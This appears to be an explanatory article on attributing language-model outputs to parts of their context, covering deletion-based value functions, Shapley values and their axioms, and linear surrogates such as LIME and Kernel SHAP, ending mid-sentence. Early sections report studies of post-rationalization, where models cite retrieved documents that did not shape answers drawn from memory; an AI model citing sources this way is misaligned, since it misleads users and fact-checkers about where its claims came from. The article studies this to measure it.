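# Shapley values and linear surrogates for attributing language model outputs to their context

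## What is measured when an output is attributed to its context

Context attribution traces a language model's response back to the parts of its prompt that led to it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given all the tokens so far, and builds a response by picking one token after another. The prompt often holds much more than the user's question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which AI search assistants use, a retriever fetches documents that look relevant and adds them to the prompt with the question. A reader may then want to know which of those documents the answer came from.

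An attribution method takes a query Q, a context and a generated response R, splits the context into sources, and gives each source one score. Whoever runs the method chooses the split, so a source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which named the task context attribution, worked mostly with sentences. This can produce many sources. The Wikipedia articles in one of its question-answering datasets averaged about 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) scored whole documents, ten per question. Whether the sum of two sources' scores can be read as their combined effect depends first on what the scores measure.

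### Causing a statement and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two relations between a source and a statement that are both called "attribution". Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support the statement. (The test in *Citation Failure* (2025) is whether the statement is true when prefixed with "according to this evidence".) Contributive attribution looks for sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues defined contributive attribution for training data, comparing the model with one that never trained on the document in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the prompt, where the comparison takes much less computation because the same model can be run again without the source.

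Corroborative and contributive methods differ most clearly when a model misreads its source. Suppose a sentence in the context gives a company's loss for the year as 40 million, and the model reports a profit of 40 million. Nothing in the context supports that claim, so a corroborative method returns nothing. Without the sentence about the loss, the model would probably never have produced the figure, so a contributive method returns that sentence, which a fact-checker would also want to see.

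A document can also support an answer without having caused it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that has the answer from training and cites a document because the document agrees with it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, because the document did not influence the answer. This is usually called post-rationalization. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

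In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models' claims came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, it must have come from memory. Across six open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation, about the same rate as claims that came from the passages.

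Abbas and colleagues tried to catch these cases with a standard entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, but it did no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary passages, but less so for their own test, where the editing had removed the claimed number from every passage. A checker that handled numbers properly should have caught this, so part of the failure seems to come from a weak classifier. Still, entailment between a document and an answer does not imply that the document influenced the answer, a point Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) make without any experiment in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

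Contributive scores are specific to one model, prompt and response, whereas support is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would support a sentence even if a different model had written it. Shapley values and linear surrogates, as researchers apply them to context, give contributive scores.

### From a response to a number

An attribution method starts with a response the model has already given, regardless of its quality. To determine what a source caused, the method must measure how strongly the model supports that response when some sources are missing.

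1. Run the model on the query with the full context, and keep the response R, with tokens r₁, r₂, and so on.
2. Pick a set S of sources to keep. Delete the text of the others and join up what remains. Running the model on this shortened prompt is an ablation.
3. Feed R back in, token by token. At each position the model has in front of it the query, the sources in S and the first part of R as originally written. Record the probability it assigns to the token that R has next, even if the model would now prefer a different one. (This practice goes by the name of teacher forcing.)
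4. Multiply the recorded probabilities. The product, p(R | S, Q), is the probability that the model would generate R word for word from the shortened prompt.

Because R stays fixed, the model writes no new text, and a single pass yields the probabilities at every position. The value function v then turns the result into a score for the set S. Nematov and colleagues take the logarithm, which makes the product a sum:

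v(S) = log p(R | S, Q) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | Q, S, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-odds instead:

v(S) = log( p / (1 − p) ), where p = p(R | S, Q)

Log-odds are a better target than probabilities for a linear model of v, because they range over the whole number line instead of being confined to between 0 and 1. For a long response, log-odds and log-probability are almost the same. Fifty tokens at a probability of 0.8 each give p of about 0.000014, so 1 − p is practically 1, and log(p/(1 − p)) is close to log p. The two differ a lot for a short, confident answer. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the log-probability goes up by about 0.1 and the log-odds by about 2.4, so a source that causes this rise looks negligible in log-probability but substantial in log-odds.

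Users often want to attribute only one sentence of a long answer. The product then covers only that sentence's tokens, each conditional on the query, the kept sources and the response so far. The same ablations work for every sentence in the response, so scoring a second one takes almost no extra computation.

Both formulas measure support for an exact string of words, so if removing a source makes the model switch to a paraphrase, v drops although the content of the answer hasn't changed. Alternatively, the model can write a fresh answer from S, and a second model, the judge, can grade whether it means the same as the original; v(S) is then the grade. Worledge and colleagues define a similar measure for training documents. In their example, the original answer gives the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers". A document counts as contributive if removing it weakens the answer to "At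 least 3,000 kilometers", but not if removing it only changes the answer to "3,475,000 meters". Grading answers this way requires a full generation and a call to the judge for every subset, and a yes-or-no grade can't show that a source made the model somewhat more confident. Nematov and colleagues use a judge model only to check the quality of their models' answers; their v is still the log-probability.

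### Knowledge from training earns no credit

Suppose the context includes a sentence giving the capital of France, and the answer is "Paris". Without that sentence, the model still answers "Paris" with near certainty, so the value v hardly changes and the sentence gets a score close to zero, even though it fully supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the behaviours of their method that users may find unintuitive.

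In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) produced this effect deliberately by fine-tuning models on cybersecurity texts, so that the content of some passages was in the weights as well as in the prompt. They compared attribution scores before and after fine-tuning. Scores shifted downward for the three methods that use the response's log-probability, including ContextCite, and changed only slightly for a fourth, which uses the model's hidden states. The ranking of the passages changed considerably for all four methods, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. Some of this change may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the knowledge it added. When they used the scores to distinguish passages whose content was in the weights from passages whose content was not, the results were near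 chance.

Trinh and colleagues count this as unfaithful attribution, because they think a passage that contributes to the answer should still count as contributing when the model has the same fact in its weights. They acknowledge that this depends on whether "contribute" refers to the passage's text or to the knowledge it carries. If attribution is defined by deletion, a near-zero score for the Paris sentence is correct, because removing the sentence changes nothing. But it would be a mistake to discard the sentence as irrelevant on the basis of that score, since a source can also score low because its content was already in the model's weights.

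Abbas and colleagues found that one of their models could produce the right value without any context for 220 of the tested claims. When they edited the passages to give a false value, the model followed it in 191 of those 220 cases. So the passage was steering the answer in most cases, even though the model could have answered without it. Deleting the passage is a poor way to detect this influence, because the model can then answer from memory. Consistent with this, the drop in likelihood after deleting a passage was a poor guide to where a claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.54 to 0.67 across the six models, and ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Every score built on v measures the effect of deleting a passage, not of altering it.

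### Later sentences hide behind earlier ones

Step 3 of the procedure feeds the original response back in, which can hide a sentence's dependence on a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that mentions someone's year of birth and a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The source shows up as expected when the first sentence is attributed, but it may not when the second is. The ablations don't remove "born in 1990" from the response so far, so the model can work out the age whether or not the source is there. The second sentence still depends on the source indirectly, through the first, but v for the second sentence does not measure that dependence.

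Scoring the whole response restores the source's attribution, because removing the source lowers the probability of the first sentence and therefore of the whole response. But the score no longer shows which sentence needed the source. A judge-scored utility, where the model writes a new answer for each subset, would also capture the dependence on the source, because neither the year nor the age would be likely to appear without it.

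Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a correction that keeps the response fixed. They score the influence of every earlier piece of text, including earlier parts of the response, on every later one. They set negative influences to zero, rescale so that the influences on each piece sum to 1, and multiply along the paths that lead back to the prompt. Suppose 0.8 of the influence on the age sentence comes from the birth sentence and 0.2 from the query, while 0.9 of the influence on the birth sentence comes from the source and 0.1 from the query. The source then receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the credit for the age, and the query receives 0.28. On tasks with several reasoning steps, they report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% over methods that attribute each piece directly to the prompt. They did not compare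 against surrogate methods such as ContextCite, and setting negative influences to zero means that the attribution omits sources that weighed against the answer. Some correction of this kind seems hard to avoid for long chains of reasoning, where nearly every sentence depends on the one before.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Removing a sentence can change what the remaining sentences mean, although the ablation is meant to remove only that sentence's information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John. The ablated context then contains a claim that the original didn't, so the change in v combines the loss of one fact with the corruption of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention replacing the deleted text with a placeholder, but they didn't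 adopt this option. Using larger sources helps, since pronouns seldom refer to something in another document, but it makes the attribution coarser.

An ablation can also remove too little. If a document has a title, the method must specify whether to remove it along with the sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the title as long as at least one sentence of the document remains. In a first version of their experiment, Abbas and colleagues edited the false numbers into the passages but left the titles unchanged, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the true year. Their measured rates roughly halved after they corrected this and discarded cases where the question itself contained the number. They substituted text rather than deleting it, but an ablation that leaves a copy of the information in a heading has the same problem.

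### Three documents and eight values

Nematov and colleagues built small test cases around an invented country, Suvsambil, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Combining two of them gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The question is what the weather is in the capital of Suvsambil. Document C names the capital, Savrak. Documents A and B are near-copies, and both say that it is sunny in Savrak. The model answers that the weather is sunny. It needs C to identify the capital and A or B for the weather there.

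Let v(S) be the log-odds of that answer given the documents in S, minus the log-odds given no documents, so that the empty context sits at 0. With three sources there are 2³ = 8 subsets:

| Documents in the prompt | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 0 |
| A, C | 6 |
| B, C | 6 |
| A, B, C | 6 |

A rise of 6 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 400, which would raise the answer's probability from 5% with no documents to about 95% with all three. The values are idealized. A real model would probably give "sunny" a slightly higher probability with A alone than with no documents, and a second report of sunshine might add a little to the effect of the first.

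The marginal contribution of a source i to a set S of other sources is v(S with i added) − v(S), the change in v when i joins S. It depends on which sources are already in S. C adds nothing to an empty prompt but adds 6 when A, B, or both are present. A adds 6 when C is the only other source present, and nothing to an empty prompt, to B alone, or to B and C together. The same is true of B, with A and B swapped.

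The simplest score for a source is the leave-one-out score, its marginal contribution to all the others, or equivalently the fall in v when that source alone leaves the full context:

- C: v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) = 6 − 0 = 6
- A: v(A, B, C) − v(B, C) = 6 − 6 = 0
- B: v(A, B, C) − v(A, C) = 6 − 6 = 0

Leave-one-out takes four evaluations of v, one for the full context and one with each source removed. Each of the three resulting scores correctly measures the effect of removing one document. But the two documents that score zero are the only ones that mention the weather. Removing either one doesn't change v, because the other still provides the information, while removing both takes v from 6 to 0. A's four marginal contributions are 0, 0, 6 and 0. Leave-one-out uses only the last, so it leaves out the 6 that A adds when C is in the prompt and B is not.

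## The Shapley value and its axioms

A's marginal contributions were 0, 0, 6 and 0, and a score that uses all four needs a weight for each. Lloyd Shapley derived a set of weights in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), a founding paper of cooperative game theory. A game in this field is a set of players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of them, usually the amount those players could earn without the others. The documents in a prompt and their value function form such a game, with the documents as the players.

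### Averaging over orders

Shapley imagined the players joining a group one at a time in random order, each receiving whatever its arrival adds. A player's value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. For a set N of n sources:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) Σ_π [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders π, and Pᵢ(π) is the set of sources that come before i in the order π. Three documents have six orders:

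| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 4 |

So C scores 4, A and B score 1 each, and the total is 6. These orders exist only in the calculation, and the documents that remain in an ablation keep their original sequence in the prompt.

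Many orders repeat the same comparison. C joins a prompt that already holds A and B in two of the six, for instance. If S is the set of sources that arrive before i, they can arrive in |S|! different sequences, and the sources after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Collecting the repeats gives the second form of the Shapley value, a weighted sum over subsets:

φᵢ(v) = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

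With three sources, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single source and 1/3 for the pair:

- A: (1/3)(0) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(6) + (1/3)(0) = 1
- C: (1/3)(0) + (1/6)(6) + (1/6)(6) + (1/3)(6) = 4

B's calculation is the same as A's. The subset form takes much less computation because ten documents have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 subsets, so 1,024 values of v are enough for all ten scores. In this form, each size of S carries the same total weight, 1/n, however many subsets of that size there are.

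Unlike leave-one-out, the Shapley value gives A and B something, because each of them would have mattered if the other had been missing.

### Four conditions on the scores

The usual argument for this average is that it's the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

Efficiency: the scores of all the documents add up to what the whole context adds to the support for the answer.

Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅)

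Symmetry: two documents get the same score if adding either one to any set of the others has the same effect.

If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v)

Dummy (or null player): a document that never changes v, whatever else is in the prompt, scores zero.

If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0

Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, a document's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

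φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w)

Shapley originally used three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists under *Shapley value* as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Under his efficiency axiom, if a group T contains every player who makes a difference, the scores within T must sum to v(T). This holds whether or not T also includes a player who makes no difference, so that player's score must be zero. His axiom therefore implies both the efficiency and dummy axioms.

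Efficiency makes the scores add up to the rise in v from the empty context to the full one, which differs from v of the full context when v(∅) isn't zero. Suppose the raw log-odds of "sunny" are −3 with no documents and +3 with all three. The scores 4, 1 and 1 add up to the rise of 6, not to the final log-odds of 3. No source gets credit for the support the answer has without any documents. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), a method for dividing credit among the sources of an AI search answer, subtracts v(∅) from every value of v at the start, as the previous section did for the weather example. This changes no marginal contribution and therefore no score.

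*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) calculates Shapley values from a nonzero baseline. It explains the sentiment score that FinBERT, a language model for financial text, gives to a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter. The sentence scores 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1. To represent these words as absent, the paper deletes "strong" and replaces "earnings" with "financial statement" and "this quarter" with "this year". The resulting neutral sentence scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They sum to 0.98, the difference between the two scores. A different neutral sentence would have changed both the individual values and their total.

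Under the dummy axiom, a document that has no effect in any combination must score zero. The converse doesn't hold, because a document can also score zero if it raises v when added to some combinations and lowers it when added to others, so that its effects average to zero.

### Why only one rule is left

It's easy to find a rule that satisfies three of the axioms:

- Dividing the total equally among all documents that ever make a difference gives A, B and C 2 each. This rule is efficient and symmetric and gives dummies nothing, but it isn't additive.
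- Dividing the total equally among all documents breaks only the dummy axiom, because a document about Suvsambil's mountains would get a share.
- Using a single fixed order, such as A, B, C, breaks only symmetry. In the weather example it gives C everything, and two interchangeable documents can get different scores just because one comes first.
- The Banzhaf value, which averages over subsets with equal weights, breaks only efficiency.

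The lecture notes *The Shapley value* state that several rules satisfy the remaining axioms if efficiency is kept but symmetry, dummy or additivity is dropped. Their proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms uses very simple games as building blocks.

For a set of sources T, the unanimity game u_T has value 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. The axioms uniquely determine the scores in the scaled game c·u_T, where the members of T are jointly worth c. Sources outside T never change the value, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Sources inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. By efficiency the scores sum to c, so each member of T gets c/|T|.

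Every game is a sum of such games. To find the amounts, start with the smallest sets and give each set T whatever part of v(T) the smaller sets inside it don't already account for. With v(∅) set to 0:

d(T) = v(T) − Σ d(R), summed over all non-empty R strictly inside T

v = Σ_T d(T) · u_T

Game theorists call the amounts d(T) Harsanyi dividends. In the weather example every single document has a dividend of 0, and so does the pair A and B. The pair A and C has a dividend of 6, as does the pair B and C. Those two pairs already add up to 12, but all three documents together are worth only 6, so the dividend of the full set is 6 − 12 = −6. Dividing each dividend equally among its members gives:

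| Set | Dividend | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 6 | 3 | – | 3 |
| B, C | 6 | – | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, C | −6 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Additivity is what permits the last step, adding up the shares from the separate games. Any rule that satisfies the four axioms must therefore arrive at 1, 1 and 4, and for a general game at

φᵢ(v) = Σ_{T containing i} d(T) / |T|

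The average over orders satisfies all four axioms. In every order the contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too. Swapping two interchangeable sources in an order swaps their contributions, so their averages are equal, as symmetry requires. A dummy contributes zero in every order. A marginal contribution under v + w is the sum of the marginal contributions under v and w, so the averages also add. The average over orders is therefore the same rule as the division of dividends.

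In his 1953 paper, Shapley considered only games in which two separate groups are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate values. Redundant documents break this condition. If documents A and B are each enough to answer a question, and each is worth 6 alone, they are still worth only 6 together, which is less than the sum of 12. The argument above does not use this condition, so the result also covers redundant documents and documents that make the answer less likely.

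Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the value of a game v even when they are applied only to v's subgames and the games obtained by adding and subtracting them. For a prompt, a subgame is the same model and the same response with a smaller set of documents. This result is relevant to someone who accepts the axioms for games in general but wonders why a rule for other games should apply to the one they are studying, because the only other games needed are built from that game.

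Young's *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition, without assuming additivity or the dummy axiom. Applied to documents, the monotonicity condition compares two value functions, say from two models. If adding document A has at least as large an effect in the first model as in the second, whatever else is in the prompt, then A's score in the first model must be at least as high. I think this condition is easier to accept than additivity because it ties a document's score directly to that document's effects.

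### Additivity across games and across documents

The additivity axiom concerns what happens to the scores when one adds two value functions defined on the same documents. The literature on retrieved documents has confused this with the additivity of a single value function, which means that v(S₁ ∪ S₂) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) for disjoint sets. Nematov and colleagues define additivity in this second sense and write that the Shapley axioms are "generally not satisfied" for retrieved documents, because the log-likelihood is non-additive and the contribution of one document depends on the others. The log-likelihood does lack this property, but the axiom doesn't require it.

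The Shapley value obeys the axiom for every v, including those with strong redundancy or synergy between documents. The uniqueness argument does not assume that v is additive across documents, and it also covers the weather example, where v is far from additive. If v were additive, there would be little reason to compute Shapley values, because a document's marginal contribution would always be the same and leave-one-out would give the same scores with far fewer model calls.

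Nematov and colleagues' value function illustrates what the axiom is for. It adds up log-probabilities token by token, so each token defines its own game, and a document's score for the response is the sum of its scores for the tokens. Suppose document B also reports the temperature, and the model answers "Sunny, 30", where each of the two parts is one token. The log-probability of "Sunny" rises by 6 in the same cases as before, and the log-probability of "30" rises by 4 only when B and C are both present.

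| Game | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sunny" | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| "30" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Whole response | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Computing the scores directly from the combined values (6 for A and C, 10 for B and C, 10 for all three) also gives 1, 3 and 6. The scores add across tokens even though neither token's game is additive across documents. The axiom still holds when v is the log-odds of a whole response, but we can't get the response's scores by adding the tokens' scores, because its log-odds aren't the sum of the tokens' log-odds.

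Additivity also means that a word's score for the difference between two outputs is the difference between its scores for each. Chen and Guo use this to explain why a classifier prefers one category to another. The same approach can explain why a model answered "sunny" rather than "cloudy", using the difference between the two log-probabilities.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, make a slip similar to the one in Nematov and colleagues. They train a small network to predict the value of a set of sentences, then write that the network "does not strictly satisfy all Shapley axioms" because they built it from data. But the axioms constrain the rule that turns values into scores, and that rule applies to any value function, including a learned one. Their own error bound relies on additivity holding for learned value functions. They write the true value function as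 the learned one plus an error term, and use additivity to split the Shapley value the same way. If the network is off by at most ε on every set, each marginal contribution is off by at most 2ε, and so is each score.

Shapley values estimated from a sample of orders can also break the axioms because of sampling error. Two interchangeable documents may get different scores, but more samples reduce this error. If a model relies more on whichever of two copies comes first, the copies have different effects on v, so symmetry doesn't require their scores to be equal.

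Nematov and colleagues are right that Shapley scores lose something when documents depend on each other, because each score can no longer be read as a separate effect that can be added to others. In the weather example, the scores of A and B add up to 2, but removing both lowers v by 6. Removing A alone leaves v unchanged, although its score is 1, and removing C lowers v by 6, although its score is 4. Efficiency guarantees only that the scores sum to v for the full set. They sum to v on every subset only if v is additive.

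### Dividing money and ranking passages

The axioms are clearly useful when there is something to divide. Patel and colleagues want AI search companies to pay the publishers whose pages they retrieve, and they define a fair payment by the four axioms. They distinguish this aim from that of most work on context attribution, which is meant for explanation, debugging or citation. They cite an estimate by the firm Seer Interactive that, as of September 2025, ordinary search results got 62% fewer clicks when Google's AI Overviews appeared above them.

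If an answer earns 60 cents for its sources, efficiency means that the payments add up to exactly 60 cents. Leave-one-out doesn't guarantee this. If the only sources are two copies of the same fact, neither gets anything, and if two documents are both indispensable, each gets the full 60 cents. Symmetry and dummy are reasonable terms for a contract. Additivity means that a publisher gets the same amount whether the company settles each answer separately or adds up the month's earnings and divides them once.

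Even for payments, the axioms aren't the only reasonable idea of fairness. Game theorists also study the core, the set of divisions under which no group receives less than it could earn alone. Chen and colleagues discuss it as a test of stability. The Shapley value fails this test in the weather example because A and C together get 5, but could produce the same answer without B and keep all 6. The only division in the core gives C everything, since A and B are substitutes and C needs only one of them. Game theory doesn't settle whether A and B deserve a payment for having been available, because that depends on what the payment is for.

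Publishers could also exploit the way the context is split into sources. Suppose two publishers each supply a page containing the whole answer. If the answer is worth 6, each page gets 3. If one publisher posts a second copy and the search engine retrieves it, the three interchangeable pages get 2 each, and that publisher's total rises to 4. Treating each publisher as a single source would prevent this, but the axioms don't specify who the players should be.

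Chen and colleagues make the broader claim that any reasonable method of ranking context should satisfy the four axioms, which seems too strong to me. On their reading, efficiency means that no value goes unexplained or counts twice, symmetry handles duplicates, dummy removes noise, and additivity allows separate scores for goals such as correctness and faithfulness. But efficiency fixes the sum of the scores, and doubling every score leaves a ranking unchanged, so efficiency can't be a requirement on rankings. Treating duplicates equally also doesn't guarantee that one of them is kept. With five copies of the weather report instead of two, C scores 5 and each copy scores 0.2. If several mildly useful documents score 0.3, a system that keeps only the top few will drop all five copies and lose the answer, even though the scores satisfy every axiom.

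### A fair share and a causal effect

The strongest objections come from work on ordinary machine-learning models, where the players are input features such as age or income. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the axioms don't make Shapley values a good measure of importance. Part of their case is about v. A model that expects an income can't run without one, so calculating v for a set of features that excludes income requires choosing what to put in its place. Filling in values that are likely given the other features can credit a feature the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. Filling in values without regard to the other features creates cases that never occur in reality. Choosing between these options takes causal reasoning that the axioms don't supply.

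This objection is weaker for retrieved documents than for sentences or words. Removing one of four documents leaves an ordinary prompt, with no need to invent a replacement, whereas deleting a sentence or word can leave text that nobody would write.

They also point out that adding a redundant feature can change the apparent importance of the others even if the model behaves the same, and this point does carry over. Without document B, the weather example is a game between A and C, which get 3 each. When the retriever adds B, the answer and its log-odds stay the same, but C rises to 4 and A falls to 1. Anyone who compares the scores across the two prompts would conclude that the model now relies on C more than on A, when the only change is the addition of a document that duplicates A's information.

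The choice of v also matters for documents, even apart from questions about deletion. Suppose one document raises the log-odds of an answer by 4 and another by 2, starting from −3, and their effects add. The first gets two-thirds of the credit on the log-odds scale and about three-quarters on the probability scale. The scores differ more when v measures something other than the model's behaviour. Patel and colleagues have a language model break the answer into key points and grade how well each source supports each point, without generating the answer again from fewer sources. Under that v, the sentence naming the capital of France earns full credit for the answer "Paris", though it scores close to zero when v is the likelihood of the response. Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms, but the choice between them could decide whether a publisher whose articles were in the training data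 gets paid.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values give people what they want from explanations, such as knowing what would have to change to get a different result. In context attribution, the corresponding question is how the answer would change if a given document were removed. Each marginal contribution measures a causal effect, since it compares two runs of the same model that differ by one document. The Shapley value averages these effects over all orders in which the documents can be added, weighting each order equally. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a group formed at random.

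Someone could run that description as an experiment by picking a number from 0 to n − 1 at random, choosing that many of the other documents at random, and measuring the effect of adding document A. The expected result is A's Shapley value, so it is a causal quantity. But the experiment gives prompts with almost no documents as much weight as prompts with nearly all of them, and a retriever that always returns ten documents never produces the small prompts. A's score of 1 comes entirely from the case where C is present and B isn't. If B is always retrieved along with A, that case never occurs, and the leave-one-out score of 0 better describes A's effect. If the retriever sometimes misses B, a better measure would weight each case by how often it occurs, and there's no reason to expect those frequencies to match Shapley's weights.

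## Linear models fitted to sampled subsets

Computing exact Shapley values requires v for every subset of the sources, and an article of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets. The usual workaround is to run the model on a small random sample of subsets, fit a linear model that predicts v from which sources are present, and use its weights as scores. The weights can be Shapley values, Banzhaf values, leave-one-out scores or something in between, depending on which subsets the regression includes and how much each one counts.

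### The common procedure

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the steps that most of these methods share. With d sources and m ablations, they are:

1. Draw m subsets of the sources at random. Write each one as a row of d zeros and ones, where zᵢ = 1 if source i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't.
2. Run the model on each subset S and record v(S).
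3. Find the intercept w₀ and the weights w₁, …, w_d that bring g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d as close as possible to the recorded values. "Close" usually means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(S) · (v(S) − g(S))², where π(S) is how much the subset S counts.
4. Report wᵢ as the score of source i.

The fitted model g is the linear surrogate. Its weights are easy to use as scores because g is additive, which means that adding source i raises the prediction by wᵢ whatever else is in the prompt. The language model may not be additive. The surrogate describes only one response to one prompt, so a new question about the same documents needs new ablations and a new fit.

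### LIME and its proximity weights

The procedure became popular with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced to explain single predictions of any classifier. For a text classifier, the sources are the words of the text. LIME randomly chooses how many words to keep, picks that many, deletes the rest, and records the probability the classifier gives to the class in question.

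Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that a complicated classifier may behave almost linearly for small changes to a text, even if it doesn't for large ones. LIME therefore gives more weight to samples that resemble the original:

π(S) = exp( −D² / σ² )

D is the cosine distance between the original text and the shortened one, and σ sets how fast a sample's weight falls as D increases. To keep the explanation short, LIME allows only K words to have nonzero coefficients. It chooses them with LASSO, a regression that penalizes large coefficients, and then refits their coefficients by weighted least squares without the penalty.

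One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have trusted it.

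The method's weak point is that it has no rule for choosing σ. For a text of ten different words, σ = 0.25 gives a weight of 0.96 to a sample that lacks one word, 0.25 to one that lacks five, and 0.0006 to one that lacks nine. With σ = 0.5, the weights are 0.99, 0.71 and 0.15. Doubling σ therefore gives nearly empty texts a real influence on the fit, when they previously had almost none.

In the weather example, with a very small σ, only the full prompt and the three prompts that lack one document affect the fit. A linear model for three sources has four free parameters, so it can match those four values exactly, and its weights are the leave-one-out scores, 6 for C and 0 for A and B. With a larger σ, prompts with fewer documents also affect the fit, so A and B get positive scores. Neither result is a mistake, but a user who leaves σ at its default unknowingly chooses between them.

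Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the original input. They suggest checking how well the surrogate fits the samples it was trained on.

### The weights that give Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's heuristic weights with ones that make the regression return Shapley values. (*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already pointed out that Shapley values correspond to one particular weighting within LIME.) Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives a subset of size s the weight

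π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The formula divides by zero for the empty set and for the full set. Lundberg and Lee treat these two weights as infinite, which means that the surrogate must be exactly right there:

w₀ = v(∅)

w₁ + … + w_d = v(N) − v(∅)

The second condition is the efficiency axiom. In practice, a program avoids infinite weights by fixing w₀ in advance, writing one of the other weights as the required total minus the rest, and solving for the remaining d − 1.

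For ten documents the weights are:

| Documents in the subset | Number of such subsets | Weight of each | Weight of all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 | 0.5625 |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 | 0.4286 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 0.36 |

The counts and totals are for each size separately: there are 10 subsets of size 1 and another 10 of size 9. A prompt with a single document has 70 times the weight of a prompt with five. Prompts that hold one document, or all but one, make up 2% of the subsets but have 39% of the finite weight. LIME gives high weights only to prompts close to the full one, whereas the weights here are equally high for nearly full and nearly empty prompts.

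With three documents the formula gives all six intermediate subsets the same weight, 1/3, so the weather example is easy to solve by hand. The constraints are w₀ = 0 and a total of 6. A and B are interchangeable, so both get some weight a, and C gets 6 − 2a. The surrogate is then off by a for four subsets (A, B, A with C, and B with C), by 6 − 2a for C alone, and by 2a for A with B. The sum of squared errors is

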